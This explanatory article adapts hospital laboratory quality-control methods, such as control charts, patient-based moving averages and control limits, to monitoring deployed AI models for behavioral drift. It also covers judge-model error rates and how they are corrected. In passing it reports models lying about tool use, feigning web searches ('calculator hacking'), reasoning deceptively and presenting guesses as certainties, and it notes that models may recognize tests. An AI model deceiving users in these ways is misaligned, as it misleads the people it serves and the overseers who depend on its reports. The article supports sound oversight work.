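# Monitoring deployed AI models through the distribution of their live outputs

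## How laboratories check an analyzer, and the same problem in a deployed AI model

A company that runs an AI model for the public can monitor it much as a hospital laboratory monitors its blood analyzers, by keeping statistics on its outputs. A model's live outputs are the responses and actions it produces for real users, as opposed to its answers on tests. The aim is to detect behavioral drift, a change over time in how often the model behaves in some way given the same kind of request. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found that people across the industry agree on the need for monitoring after release, but that the methods and even the vocabulary are still "nascent". Laboratories have worked on their version of the problem since 1950.

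### The control chart

A wrong laboratory result looks just like a right one. Westgard's *QC – The Idea* gives the example of a test result of 247, which nobody can judge just by looking at it. If the 247 comes from a sample that the laboratory has measured many times before, usually with values between 240 and 260, the laboratory can compare it with those values. Since it falls within that range, the patients' results from the same session are probably sound too. Such a sample is called control material. Its content is known, and the laboratory measures it at intervals to check an analyzer.

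The statistics came from industry, where Walter Shewhart, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed in a 1931 book how to set limits within which a routine process should stay. Stanley Levey and Elmer Jennings brought the method into clinical laboratories in 1950. According to MLO's *The most purely patient-based quality control*, an article in the laboratory trade press, they charted duplicate measurements of patients' specimens because commercial control materials did not yet exist. This was awkward because the true level differed from one specimen to the next. In 1952 Henry and Segalove repeatedly measured one stable sample and plotted each value. Laboratories still use that version and call it a Levey-Jennings chart.

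Barry's *The Levey-Jennings Control Chart* works through a cholesterol example. The laboratory first measures its control material at least 20 times over at least 10 days, while the analyzer is working properly. The values average 200 mg/dL, with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how far values scatter around their mean) of 4. The chart has time along the bottom and a horizontal line at 200. Other lines mark 1, 2 and 3 SD above and below the mean, at 196 and 204, 192 and 208, and 188 and 212. If the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal curve, about 68% of values from a properly working analyzer fall within the 1 SD lines, 95% within 2 SD and 99.7% within 3 SD.

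Staff then plot each new control value and decide whether to release the patients' results that go with it. On day 5 of Barry's practice data, the control reads 186, below the lower 3 SD line. A properly working analyzer would produce a value outside the 3 SD lines about three times in a thousand, so staff hold back the patients' results and look for a fault. On day 17, the control reads 209, just past the upper 2 SD line. This is harder to interpret because one value in 20 falls outside the 2 SD lines when nothing is wrong.

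Faults change the pattern in two ways. A systematic error shifts the mean. For example, an analyzer that starts reading 8 mg/dL too high produces control values scattered around 208 instead of 200. A random error widens the spread, so values cross both the upper and lower lines while the mean stays the same. An analyzer can have both kinds of error at once.

Two probabilities describe how well a check works. The false rejection rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and the error detection rate is the probability that it raises one when a change of a stated size has occurred. Westgard, in *QC – The Chances of Rejection*, compares a check to a fire alarm, which should ignore a lit match but always detect a burning desk. He suggests aiming for an error detection rate of 90% and a false rejection rate of 5% or less.

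A single control measurement falls well short of that. If the analyzer reads 8 mg/dL too high, a shift of 2 SD, half of its control values fall outside alarm limits set at 2 SD, but so do about 5% of values from an analyzer that is working properly. Widening the limits to 3 SD cuts false alarms to 0.3%, but it also lowers the chance of catching the fault at any one check to 16%. Much of later quality control consists of ways around this trade-off.

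The early charts set their limits from the analyzer's own variability alone, so an imprecise method got wide limits regardless of how much error a patient could tolerate (Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues, 2022, *Internal quality control*). Laboratories now also set a total allowable error, the largest error that would leave medical decisions unaffected. For an AI model, the counterpart is an allowable shift, the largest change in a measured behavior that its overseers are willing to leave uncorrected.

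### Why laboratories turned to patients' own results

Checks with control material can miss faults, partly because hours can pass between them. US rules allow up to 24 hours between checks in chemistry and 8 in hematology. *Trying your patience while trying out Patient-Based QC* (Westgard, 2020) cites a survey of 21 American academic laboratories that found intervals of 2 to 24 hours on busy analyzers. A fault that starts just after a check can spoil every result until the next one. Some faults never show up in control measurements. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, give the examples of electronic noise and of a clot in the pipette, which may be gone by the time staff next measure a control. Errors from gradually deteriorating reagents or worn hardware can also stay below the alarm threshold for long periods, according to *Clustering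 of patient-derived laboratory data*.

The other gap is in the material itself. Manufacturers add stabilizers and preservatives to make it keep, and some start from horse or bovine serum because it is cheaper than human serum. The material may therefore respond to a fault differently from a patient's blood. Laboratories call a material commutable when it responds in the same way, but often it does not. *Past, present, and future of laboratory quality control* (Katayev and Fleming, 2020) cites a study that found significant departures from commutability in over 40% of the commercial materials tested. A laboratory relying on such a material may reject good results, or release bad ones when its control chart shows no problem.

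In 1965 R. G. Hoffmann and M. E. Waid proposed a second check, the "average of normals", that needs no control material. The laboratory averages the patients' results that fall more or less within the normal range and charts the average. One patient's sodium level is almost useless for checking the analyzer because patients differ, but the average over many patients from a steady population hardly moves, so a shift means that something has changed. The check uses results the laboratory already has, so it needs no extra samples, and commutability is not an issue because the samples come from patients. The general name is patient-based quality control, or patient-based real-time quality control (PBRTQC) when it runs continuously, usually on a moving average.

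As Ricós and colleagues note, the method detects a change in an analyzer's error without measuring the error itself, because nobody knows the patients' true values. The average also moves when the patients change. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, describes hospital averages going out of limits more often in the evenings and at weekends, with high glucose and low sodium. The magazine predicted that, as analyzers improved, investigations of odd averages in hospitals would more often find a change in the patients than a fault in the machine.

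Specialists disagree about how much the method is worth. Westgard is a skeptic: he remarks that the field has "re-discovered" patient-based control about every 15 years, and he thinks it can add to control material but is unlikely to replace it completely. On replacement, at least, some leading proponents agree. van Rossum, Bietenbeck and Cervinski (2021), in *Benefits, limitations and controversies on patient-based real-time quality control*, argue that it can now significantly improve quality control, and still call control material an essential part of any plan. (Van Rossum owns a company that sells software for setting it up.)

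### What can change in a deployed model

Users think of "the model" as one thing, but it has several parts. The weights are the numbers that training produced. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation. Other software controls the model's settings, looks up documents, runs tools, and filters inputs and outputs. All of this runs on servers full of specialized chips. An engineer can change any of these parts without changing the product's name.

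New weights can change a deployed model's behavior, and Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models under unchanged names. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds that prompt changes, document retrieval, safety patches and new tools can also shift behavior. Settings matter as well. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore change a model's behavior without changing its weights.

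Outputs also vary when nothing has changed, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. Kaplan considers a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Unless the researchers know how much the rate would differ between two runs of an unchanged model, he argues, they have a reading from an uncalibrated instrument. Laboratories estimate this normal variation for an analyzer from the 20 measurements behind a Levey-Jennings chart.

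Statisticians already treat the two problems as one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor of a deployed model by its alarm time,

τ = the first t at which W_t > b,

where W_t is a statistic computed from the outputs up to time t, and the monitor's designers choose the threshold b to keep false alarms rare while behavior matches a reference period. Barry's chart with 3 SD limits is a simple case. W_t is the distance of the latest control value from 200, divided by 4, and b is 3. On day 5 the value of 186 gives W = 3.5, so τ = 5. The same formula serves for a rate of refusals, though it leaves open where the rate comes from and what a crossing means.

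### Three reasons for the same alarm

Take an invented assistant that refuses 4% of the requests it receives. Its operator charts the rate, and one week the chart reads 6%.

The system may have changed. Suppose somebody added a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to decline questions about drug doses. If those questions make up 2% of all requests and the assistant used to answer every one, refusals rise from 4% to 6%.

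The users may have changed instead. Suppose that 5% of requests touch on sensitive subjects, and the assistant refuses 42% of those and 2% of everything else. Its overall refusal rate is 0.05 × 42% + 0.95 × 2% = 4%. If the sensitive share doubles to 10%, the rate rises to 0.10 × 42% + 0.90 × 2% = 6%, although the assistant treats each kind of request as it did before. On the chart, this change in traffic mix (the shares of different users and kinds of request that the model receives) looks the same as behavioral drift.

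The last possible cause is a change in how refusals are counted. Because nobody can read every conversation, the operator uses a judge model, an AI model or classifier that labels another model's outputs, to mark each response as a refusal or not. Suppose an update makes the judge count partial answers as refusals. If partial answers are 2% of outputs, the measured refusal rate rises from 4% to 6% even though neither the assistant nor its users have changed.

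A laboratory has no real equivalent of that last case, because the analyzer it monitors also produces the numbers. A model's overseers have to monitor a second instrument, the judge. Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes mostly cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. That holds only as long as the judge itself stays the same. A steady rate also doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. The assistant could start refusing more of every kind of request in a week when fewer sensitive requests arrive, leaving the overall refusal rate at 4%.

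### Where the comparison holds

Part by part, the laboratory and the deployed model line up as follows. The pairings are inference from how each system works.

| In the laboratory | In a deployed AI model | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer | Weights, system prompt, software and hardware together | Fair: the model has more parts that can change unannounced |
| Patient's result | A live output with the judge model's label | Weaker: the label adds a second instrument |
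| Control material | A fixed set of test prompts | Fair: some models can recognize a test |
| Mix of patients | Traffic mix | Close |
| Systematic error | A lasting shift in the refusal rate | Close for detecting a change |
| Total allowable error | Allowable shift | Weaker: no medical standard to derive it from |
| True value of the sample | None; a "correct" refusal rate is a matter of judgment | Weak |

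The last row matters most. A blood sample contains a definite amount of cholesterol, whatever the analyzer reads. Laboratories often don't know the true value of their control material either, as Gruber and colleagues acknowledge, so they use the average from a group of laboratories with the same equipment and the same batch of material. But that average is an estimate of a real quantity, and a refusal rate has no such true value to check it against. Kaplan had to decide which answers in his tests counted as aligned. He counted hedged answers as failures, but another researcher might have accepted some of them. If the assistant's extra refusals all went to people asking for help with a crime, many overseers would call a rise in the refusal rate from 4% to 6% an improvement.

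The lack of true values is less of a problem for detecting a change than for deciding how to respond to it, since Hoffmann and Waid's method doesn't need them. A laboratory that finds its analyzer reading 8 mg/dL too high recalibrates it until the control reads 200 again. The assistant's operator may find the exact line in the system prompt that raised refusals to 6% and still have to decide whether to remove it.

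## Turning live outputs into numbers

The operator of a deployed model has to decide what to count before charting anything. Some counts need only a short script, while others need a judge model to read each conversation.

| Quantity | Cost | Access needed | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Almost nothing | A character count, no text | New weights, new instructions on length, longer questions |
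| Tool use | Almost nothing | Logs of tool calls | A new or broken tool, a new habit of calling one, new tasks |
| Word frequencies | Almost nothing | Text of the outputs, read by software | A change of style, new topics |
| Refusal rate | Low with a word list, higher with a judge | Outputs, and requests to recognize partial refusals | New safety training or system prompt, more sensitive requests |
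| Judge scores | One model call per output | The conversation, sometimes the model's reasoning | Any change in the behavior the judge looks for, or in the judge |
| Distance from a stored reference | The cost of sorting outputs into categories | Only the category counts, once sorted | Any shift between categories, in either direction |

### Counts that need no judge

Length demands the least access because the operator can keep the character count and discard the text. It can react strongly to new weights. On one of its health tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's answers ran to 3,893 characters against 3,308 for GPT-5.4, an increase of 18%. A length chart would probably show a jump like that at once, but it couldn't show whether the answers had improved. (On that test they had, even after an adjustment for length.)

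Tool logs record what a model did but not why. Some of OpenAI's models developed a habit the company calls calculator hacking, in which they use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though they had searched for something. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in 11 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. An extra 24 cases in 100,000 would barely change a count of browser calls, so a person or an automated system has to read what the model typed into the browser to find them.

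Word lists are easy to run, but their accuracy varies widely. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a hand check of 60 responses for each of three lists. The apology list was right 88% of the time and the refusal list 77%, but the hedging list was right only 18% of the time because it mostly picked up hedging inside fiction. An operator who charted hedging with that list might see an increase when more users asked for stories.

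Another problem with refusals is that their meaning can change with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a move from outright refusals to "safe-completions", answers that help as far as the safety policy allows. A model trained this way may refuse less often without being any more willing to help with something dangerous, so an operator who kept charting refusals across that upgrade would be comparing two different policies.

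### Distance from a stored reference

To catch changes that a single rate would miss, an operator can sort all outputs into categories and compare this week's shares with stored ones. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, use two measures for such comparisons. The simpler is the total variation distance,

D_TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|,

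where p_i is the share of category i in the reference and q_i its share now. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common. Suppose the assistant from the earlier example used to give 90% full answers, 6% partial answers and 4% refusals, and now gives 86%, 8% and 6%. The distance is ½ × (0.04 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.04, meaning that 4% of outputs have moved to another category.

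The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both distributions with their midpoint, m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2:

D_JS = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i).

It also runs from 0 to 1, but the same change gives only about 0.003. Its advantage is that it reacts strongly to new kinds of output. It is about 0.01 if 2% of outputs move into a previously empty category, but stays below 0.001 if they move between two categories that each hold half of the outputs.

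Neither measure can be negative, so two samples from an unchanged model will nearly always be some distance apart. With 1,000 outputs in each sample and the reference shares above, the total variation distance for an unchanged model averages about 0.013. Using finer categories raises that average, so the baseline has to be the typical distance between ordinary weeks rather than zero.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino ran the same prompt many times under fixed conditions, for tasks such as classifying borrowers, and sorted the answers by hand. Applying the distance to live outputs is an inference from their work. With live outputs, the distance would also change with the mix of incoming requests, and a judge model would have to sort the answers.

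### The judge's errors

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, puts the price of one call to a strong judge at $0.00156 and to a cheap one at $0.000195. Judging a million outputs would cost $1,560 with the strong judge or $195 with the cheap one. An operator who produces that many a day can reduce the daily cost by judging only a random sample.

The judge may also need to see things the user doesn't, such as the model's reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this by hiding the models' reasoning from a judge. Their estimates of misbehavior rates became only slightly worse on average, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a certainty.

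Like an analyzer, a judge makes errors, and they are of two kinds. Its sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it marks as refusals. Its specificity is the share of all other outputs that it correctly leaves unmarked. Together they determine the rate on the chart, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

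Suppose the true refusal rate is 4%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In every 100 outputs, the judge correctly marks an average of 3.6 of the 4 refusals and wrongly marks 0.96 of the other 96 outputs as refusals, so the measured rate is 4.56%. If the specificity falls to 98%, the wrong marks double to 1.92 and the measured rate rises to 5.52%, though the model has not changed.

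Specificity matters so much because most outputs aren't refusals. At a true refusal rate of 4%, losing a point of specificity changes the measured rate 24 times as much as losing a point of sensitivity. The judge's errors also make real changes look smaller. A true rise from 4% to 6% appears as a rise from 4.56% to 6.34%, or 1.78 points instead of 2.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

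true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the original figures, the formula gives (0.0456 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.04, which is correct. But the correction works only with up-to-date error rates, so an operator who doesn't know that the specificity has fallen will put 5.52% into the same formula and get 5.1% instead of 4%.

Those rates have to be estimated from outputs that people have labeled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, and small samples make the estimates imprecise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The judge was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere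 from 91% to 99%, which is too wide a range to be of much use for a behavior as uncommon as the assistant's refusals.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to little more than 1. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge used on agents that handled customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the defects. In the paper's rough illustration, if such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. If it flags nothing, no formula can recover the true share.

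Many audits instead report precision, the share of flagged outputs that deserved the flag. For *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), one person checked 650 labels without seeing the model's answers, which gave the precision of each label but not its sensitivity. Precision also depends on how common the behavior is, so it doesn't carry over from one model to the next.

Correcting for a monitor's errors can change the measured difference between models, as figures for OpenAI's monitor of deceptive reasoning show. According to the think tank AEI, the monitor flagged 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking, with a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. If OpenAI measured both precision and sensitivity on o3's responses, the monitor's specificity is about 99%, and the corrected rates are 4.6% for o3 and 1.4% for GPT-5-thinking. Deceptive reasoning would then have fallen by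 70%, compared with 56% based on the raw flags.

Even a judge's sensitivity can vary with the cases it grades. When OpenAI tested its monitor for misbehaving coding agents on real internal transcripts, the monitor caught 97.6% of clearly severe cases but only 69% of borderline ones. If a model's misbehavior became milder, such a monitor would report fewer severe cases partly because it missed more of them.

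### When the judge changes

A judge that an operator rents from another company can change without notice. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Gemini model changed its labels when it re-scored 150 answers a day after first scoring them, although the researchers had changed nothing. A Claude model that re-scored the same answers repeated 95.3% of its main yes-or-no decisions. The researchers then fixed the Gemini judge to one version and re-scored every comparison that included scores from before and after the update.

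Announced upgrades can also change how a judge model scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, a shift that resembles an analyzer's systematic error and that recalibration can largely correct. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so spot checks of its reasoning would not have revealed the problem. The same upgrade didn't cause this problem on code reviews, so an operator has to test a judge on the kind of output it will score.

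The obvious safeguard is to freeze the judge's version, instructions and settings. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports that switching the judge model changed the labels three to five times as much as quadrupling the amount of conversation the judge could see. By contrast, Sheahan and Carroll's ranking of 15 models barely changed when they swapped one OpenAI judge for another. But a uniform shift in scores can leave a ranking unchanged and still trigger an alarm on a control chart.

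Freezing the judge works only while that model remains available. A provider withdrew one of the judges during the study reported in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). An operator can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines.

Re-scoring a stored set of outputs at intervals shows whether the judge has changed, much as laboratories use control material to check an analyzer. *LLM Judges as Raters* used 12 fixed essays. Li used a set with human labels, from which the current judge re-scores one item at regular intervals while it scores the incoming outputs. Changes in the monitored model can't affect the stored items, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels suggests that the judge has changed. If that gap raises an alarm before the main chart does, or within a set number of outputs afterwards, the operator attributes the change to the judge.

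Li tried this on two public datasets with real changes of judge. On the first, the method detected a switch between two Gemini versions in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to diagnose because it also disturbed the main chart, but the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

The right size for the stored set depends on the fault. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 scores before trusting a new judge. They check first whether scores have bunched together, then whether items have changed order, and last whether the average has shifted. Recalibration helps only with a shifted average. If items have changed order, the operator has to re-score the old outputs with the new judge. If scores have bunched together, the new judge is unusable for that task.

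A stored set contains only old outputs, so it can miss a decline in the judge's accuracy on new ones. If a new model declines requests so tactfully that the judge classifies its refusals as answers, the judge's sensitivity on live outputs will fall while its scores on the stored set stay the same. To catch this, people have to label a random sample of recent outputs, including ones the judge didn't flag. Random sampling is inefficient when refusals are rare. At a refusal rate of 4%, 400 outputs contain about 16 refusals, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Labeling extra flagged outputs helps, as long as the operator corrects for the oversampling when calculating sensitivity.

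Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, two of the researchers agreed with each other slightly less than one of them agreed with the judge. OpenAI's judge of factual accuracy agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims, and a closer look at the disagreements suggested that the judge tended to find more of the real errors than the reviewers did.

### Measuring behavior without reading conversations

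Having people label outputs conflicts with privacy, because they have to read what users wrote. Developers have mostly responded by having models read the text instead and showing researchers only totals and summaries.

The most fully documented example is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic partners. The researchers looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions to the AI. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated those on scales from "none" to "severe" and summarized the behavior it found. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without quoting anyone.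 Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

To check the judge, one person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, and the team chose to include many severe ones. Agreement combines both kinds of error, so these figures can't be used in the correction formula. The screening step also loses cases before they reach the judge. In a separate test, it discarded 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

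OpenAI's version covers more behaviors but includes less information about the judge. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. A GPT-5 Thinking judge with fixed instructions looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the team published only aggregate rates. The rate of "lying about tools", for example, rose from 65 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues say OpenAI had validated the judge's instructions earlier, but they give no error rates, which matter greatly for behavior this rare.

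Privacy rules also limit which conversations a team can measure. The OpenAI team left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business customers and users who had opted out of data sharing. Their charts would not have shown a fault that affected only conversations with attached files.

Removing personal details can create errors. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 before release on conversations with personal details removed, it appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. The company suspected its privacy software was causing false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. An operator would therefore need to freeze and re-test that software along with the judge.

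## Moving averages of patient results applied to model outputs

Once every output has a number or a label, the operator can average the outputs as they arrive and chart the average. Most of the work is choosing which results to include, how to average them, how many to average at once, and where to set the control limits that raise an alarm when crossed. The evidence for these choices comes from laboratories, so applying it to a model's outputs is an inference.

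### Choosing which results count

A laboratory first removes results that don't come from patients, such as results from control samples and research specimens. An operator would likewise leave out the model's responses to its staff's test messages and to automated requests that check whether the service is running.

Many laboratories then set truncation limits and leave any result outside them out of the average. One extreme result can noticeably move an average of 25. Excluding such results makes the average steadier, so the laboratory can use tighter control limits and detect smaller errors. *Optimizing moving average control procedures for small-volume laboratories* (Lukić and Ignjatović, 2019) tested this on six months of results from an outpatient laboratory in Belgrade. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, had a median of 70 μmol/L, but the highest result was 971. Excluding results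 above 150 made the chart better at detecting errors, especially upward ones.

But tight limits can hide the largest errors. Van Rossum simulated faults in a chart that averaged 25 sodium results at a time and excluded any below 120 or above 160 mmol/L. The chart detected a 10% error quickly but could not detect a 20% error. A typical sodium level is about 140, so an analyzer that reads 10% too high reports about 154, which is within the limits. At 20% too high it reports about 168, so the chart excludes nearly all the faulty results and has almost nothing new to average.

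Lukić and Ignjatović had the same problem with albumin, a blood protein with a median of 43 g/L in their data. Ignoring results below 30 didn't help with small errors, and it stopped the chart from detecting drops of more than 30%, because these push a typical result below the limit.

An AI operator could repeat this mistake by filtering out odd outputs before counting. Suppose the refusal chart's software skips responses under 20 characters as glitches. If the assistant starts refusing slightly more often in its usual full sentences, the chart will show it. But if a much worse fault makes it answer one request in five with a bare "I can't help", the filter discards those responses and the measured refusal rate stays at 4%. A chart of the share of outputs discarded would expose the fault by jumping to 20%.

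*Impact of combining data from multiple instruments on performance* describes winsorizing, another way to limit the effect of outliers. The laboratory replaces an extreme result with the nearest limit instead of discarding it. In the sodium example, 168 would enter the average as 160, and a run of such results would soon raise an alarm.

### Ways of averaging

Some data need a transformation first. Response lengths, for example, are usually skewed, because a few answers are far longer than the rest. Four answers of 500, 800, 1,000 and 20,000 characters have a mean of 5,575, which describes none of them. Averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 1,680. The Box–Cox transformation is a more general version:

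y = (x^a − 1)/a, or ln x when a = 0.

Software chooses the value of a that brings the data closest to a normal distribution.

The simple moving average at result t is

z_t = (x_t + x_(t−1) + … + x_(t−n+1)) / n,

where x_t is the latest result and n is the block size, the number of results in each average. Each new result pushes out the oldest. A moving median uses the middle value of the block instead. *Impact of combining data from multiple instruments on performance* chose it for sodium because it gave fewer false alarms than the average and detected errors better.

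The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) never drops a result completely but gives older ones less and less weight:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1).

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) with λ = 0.1 gives the newest result a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. If results are independent, the EWMA varies about as much as a simple average of 2/λ − 1 results, or 19 here. Lukić and Ignjatović found the simple average best for sodium and albumin and the EWMA best for creatinine and potassium.

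Blood-cell analyzers often use an algorithm by Brian Bull. Abbott's *CELL-DYN 3000 System Operator's Manual* (1995) describes it working on batches of 20 patients, with inclusion limits wide enough to keep at least 95% of results. In its basic form, it takes the square root of each result's distance from the previous average B, keeps the plus or minus sign, and averages the roots:

S = (1/n) Σ sign(x_j − B) √|x_j − B|.

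The new average is B + S², or B − S² if S is negative, where B is the previous average and S is the mean of the signed square roots of each reading's difference from B. For example, if B is 90 and a batch has readings of 86, 91, 94 and 115, the signed roots are −2, 1, 2 and 5. S is then 1.5 and the new average is 92.25. The ordinary mean of the batch is 96.5 because of the single reading of 115.

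The algorithm resists outliers, which can make it slow to detect shifts. Oprea, Hutanu and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Control Strategy for Automated CBC*, cite an evaluation in which the algorithm needed nine batches, or 180 patients at the usual batch size, to detect a 2 SD shift in some measures. *Exponentially adjusted moving mean procedure for quality control* (1996) extended the algorithm to other batch sizes and weights.

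Neither the median nor Bull's algorithm is suitable for tracking refusals. If a refusal scores 1 and any other output scores 0, the median is 0 whenever fewer than half of the outputs are refusals. With blocks of 200 and a true refusal rate of 4%, Bull's algorithm would settle near 0.2%. Both methods treat rare values as outliers, but the operator wants to count refusals even when they are rare. A simple average or an EWMA doesn't have this problem.

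### The moving rate of positive results

Laboratories sometimes turn ordinary measurements into yes-or-no results on purpose. He, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *A study of the moving rate of positive results*, did this with procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, at a hospital in Guangzhou that ran about ten tests a day. They scored each result T as 1 if it was above a cut-off and 0 if not, and charted the percentage of 1s:

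MR_t = (T_t + T_(t−1) + … + T_(t−n+1)) / n × 100%.

The study used the first 1,000 of its 2,434 results to set the limits and the rest to test them. With a cut-off of 0.07 ng/mL and blocks of ten, the chart caught every inserted upward error of 0.06 ng/mL or more within a day's ten results. The moving average could not reliably catch any error up to 1 ng/mL that quickly. The hospital's control samples had a 95% chance of detecting an upward error only once it reached 0.24 ng/mL.

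The method worked because so many patients had results close to the cut-off. About half of all results were above 0.07, so even a small error moved many across the cut-off, whereas a few very ill patients dominated the moving average. But the chart could detect only upward errors, because its lower control limit was below 0%. A second chart with a cut-off of 0.03 detected downward errors, but only those of at least 0.4 ng/mL.

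Averages can still be better for large errors. *Patient-based quality control for glucometers* (Lim, Badrick and Loh, 2020) compared the two methods using 12,334 blood sugar results from one hospital ward. Counting results above 6.2 mmol/L in blocks of 270 detected an upward error of 0.3 mmol/L every time, after a median of 992 results. A moving average of 40 results detected the same error only 69% of the time, after a median of 1,718 results. For a downward error of 1.5 mmol/L, the moving average was faster, taking 119 results against 197.

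Refusals are already yes-or-no results, so their moving rate is the refusal rate over the last n outputs. An operator can convert other measures to yes-or-no results with a cut-off. For example, if a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10, the operator can chart the share scoring below 7. The cut-off should be near scores that many answers receive, or a small change in quality will barely move the share.

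*Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each patient's result has changed more than expected since that patient's previous one, and charts the percentage of patients whose results have. An operator might do something similar with businesses that send the same automated request every day.

### Setting the control limits

The usual control limits are 3 SD above and below the mean of the charted average during a period when the system was sound. For a refusal rate p in blocks of n independent outputs,

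SD = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a refusal rate of 4%, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.4 percentage points for blocks of 200 outputs, 0.44 for blocks of 2,000 and 0.20 for blocks of 10,000.

How strict a published limit is depends on which SD it refers to. *Time-of-Day-Associated Variation in Serum CO2 Patient-Result Distribution*, from October 2026, uses blocks of 15 results and limits of 1.2 SD. If that is the SD of single results, the limits are less strict than they look. The average of 15 independent results has an SD about a quarter as large, so the limits would be more than 4 SD of the average from the mean.

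Real results are often not independent. *Next-Generation Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Models*, by Duan, Zhang and colleagues, gives examples such as early-morning samples, which come mostly from hospitalized patients, and traces of one sample that carry over into the next. Model outputs cluster in similar ways. One user may send the same sensitive request 50 times, and a long conversation may contain a run of refusals. Refusal rates therefore tend to vary more from block to block than the formula predicts, and limits based on the formula will raise too many false alarms.

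A safer approach is to take the limits from blocks the operator has observed. Lukić and Ignjatović used the highest and lowest averages in their six months of data. In *Recommendation for performance verification of patient-based real-time quality control*, Loh, Bietenbeck and colleagues advise collecting at least six months of results, preferably a year, covering at least two batches of reagent, and excluding any period with known errors. An operator who changes the system prompt every few weeks will never have six months of outputs from an unchanged system, so the limits will be based on less data.

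The reference period may also contain faults that nobody noticed. Duan and colleagues call the lack of reliably labeled data a significant problem, because staff can miss a real error or dismiss it. When the limits are set at the highest and lowest values on record, one such fault can widen them enough to hide the next fault of the same size.

### How many outputs to average

Laboratories choose very different block sizes. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* uses blocks of 10 results for albumin and 100 for AST, a liver enzyme. Monitoring refusals requires much larger blocks, because at a refusal rate of 4%, a block of 100 outputs contains only about four.

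Suppose the operator divides the outputs into separate blocks of 200, 2,000 or 10,000 and wants to detect a rise in refusals. The number of refusals in a block, X, follows a binomial distribution if outputs are independent. The chance of at least c refusals among n outputs is

P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed from k = c to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n.

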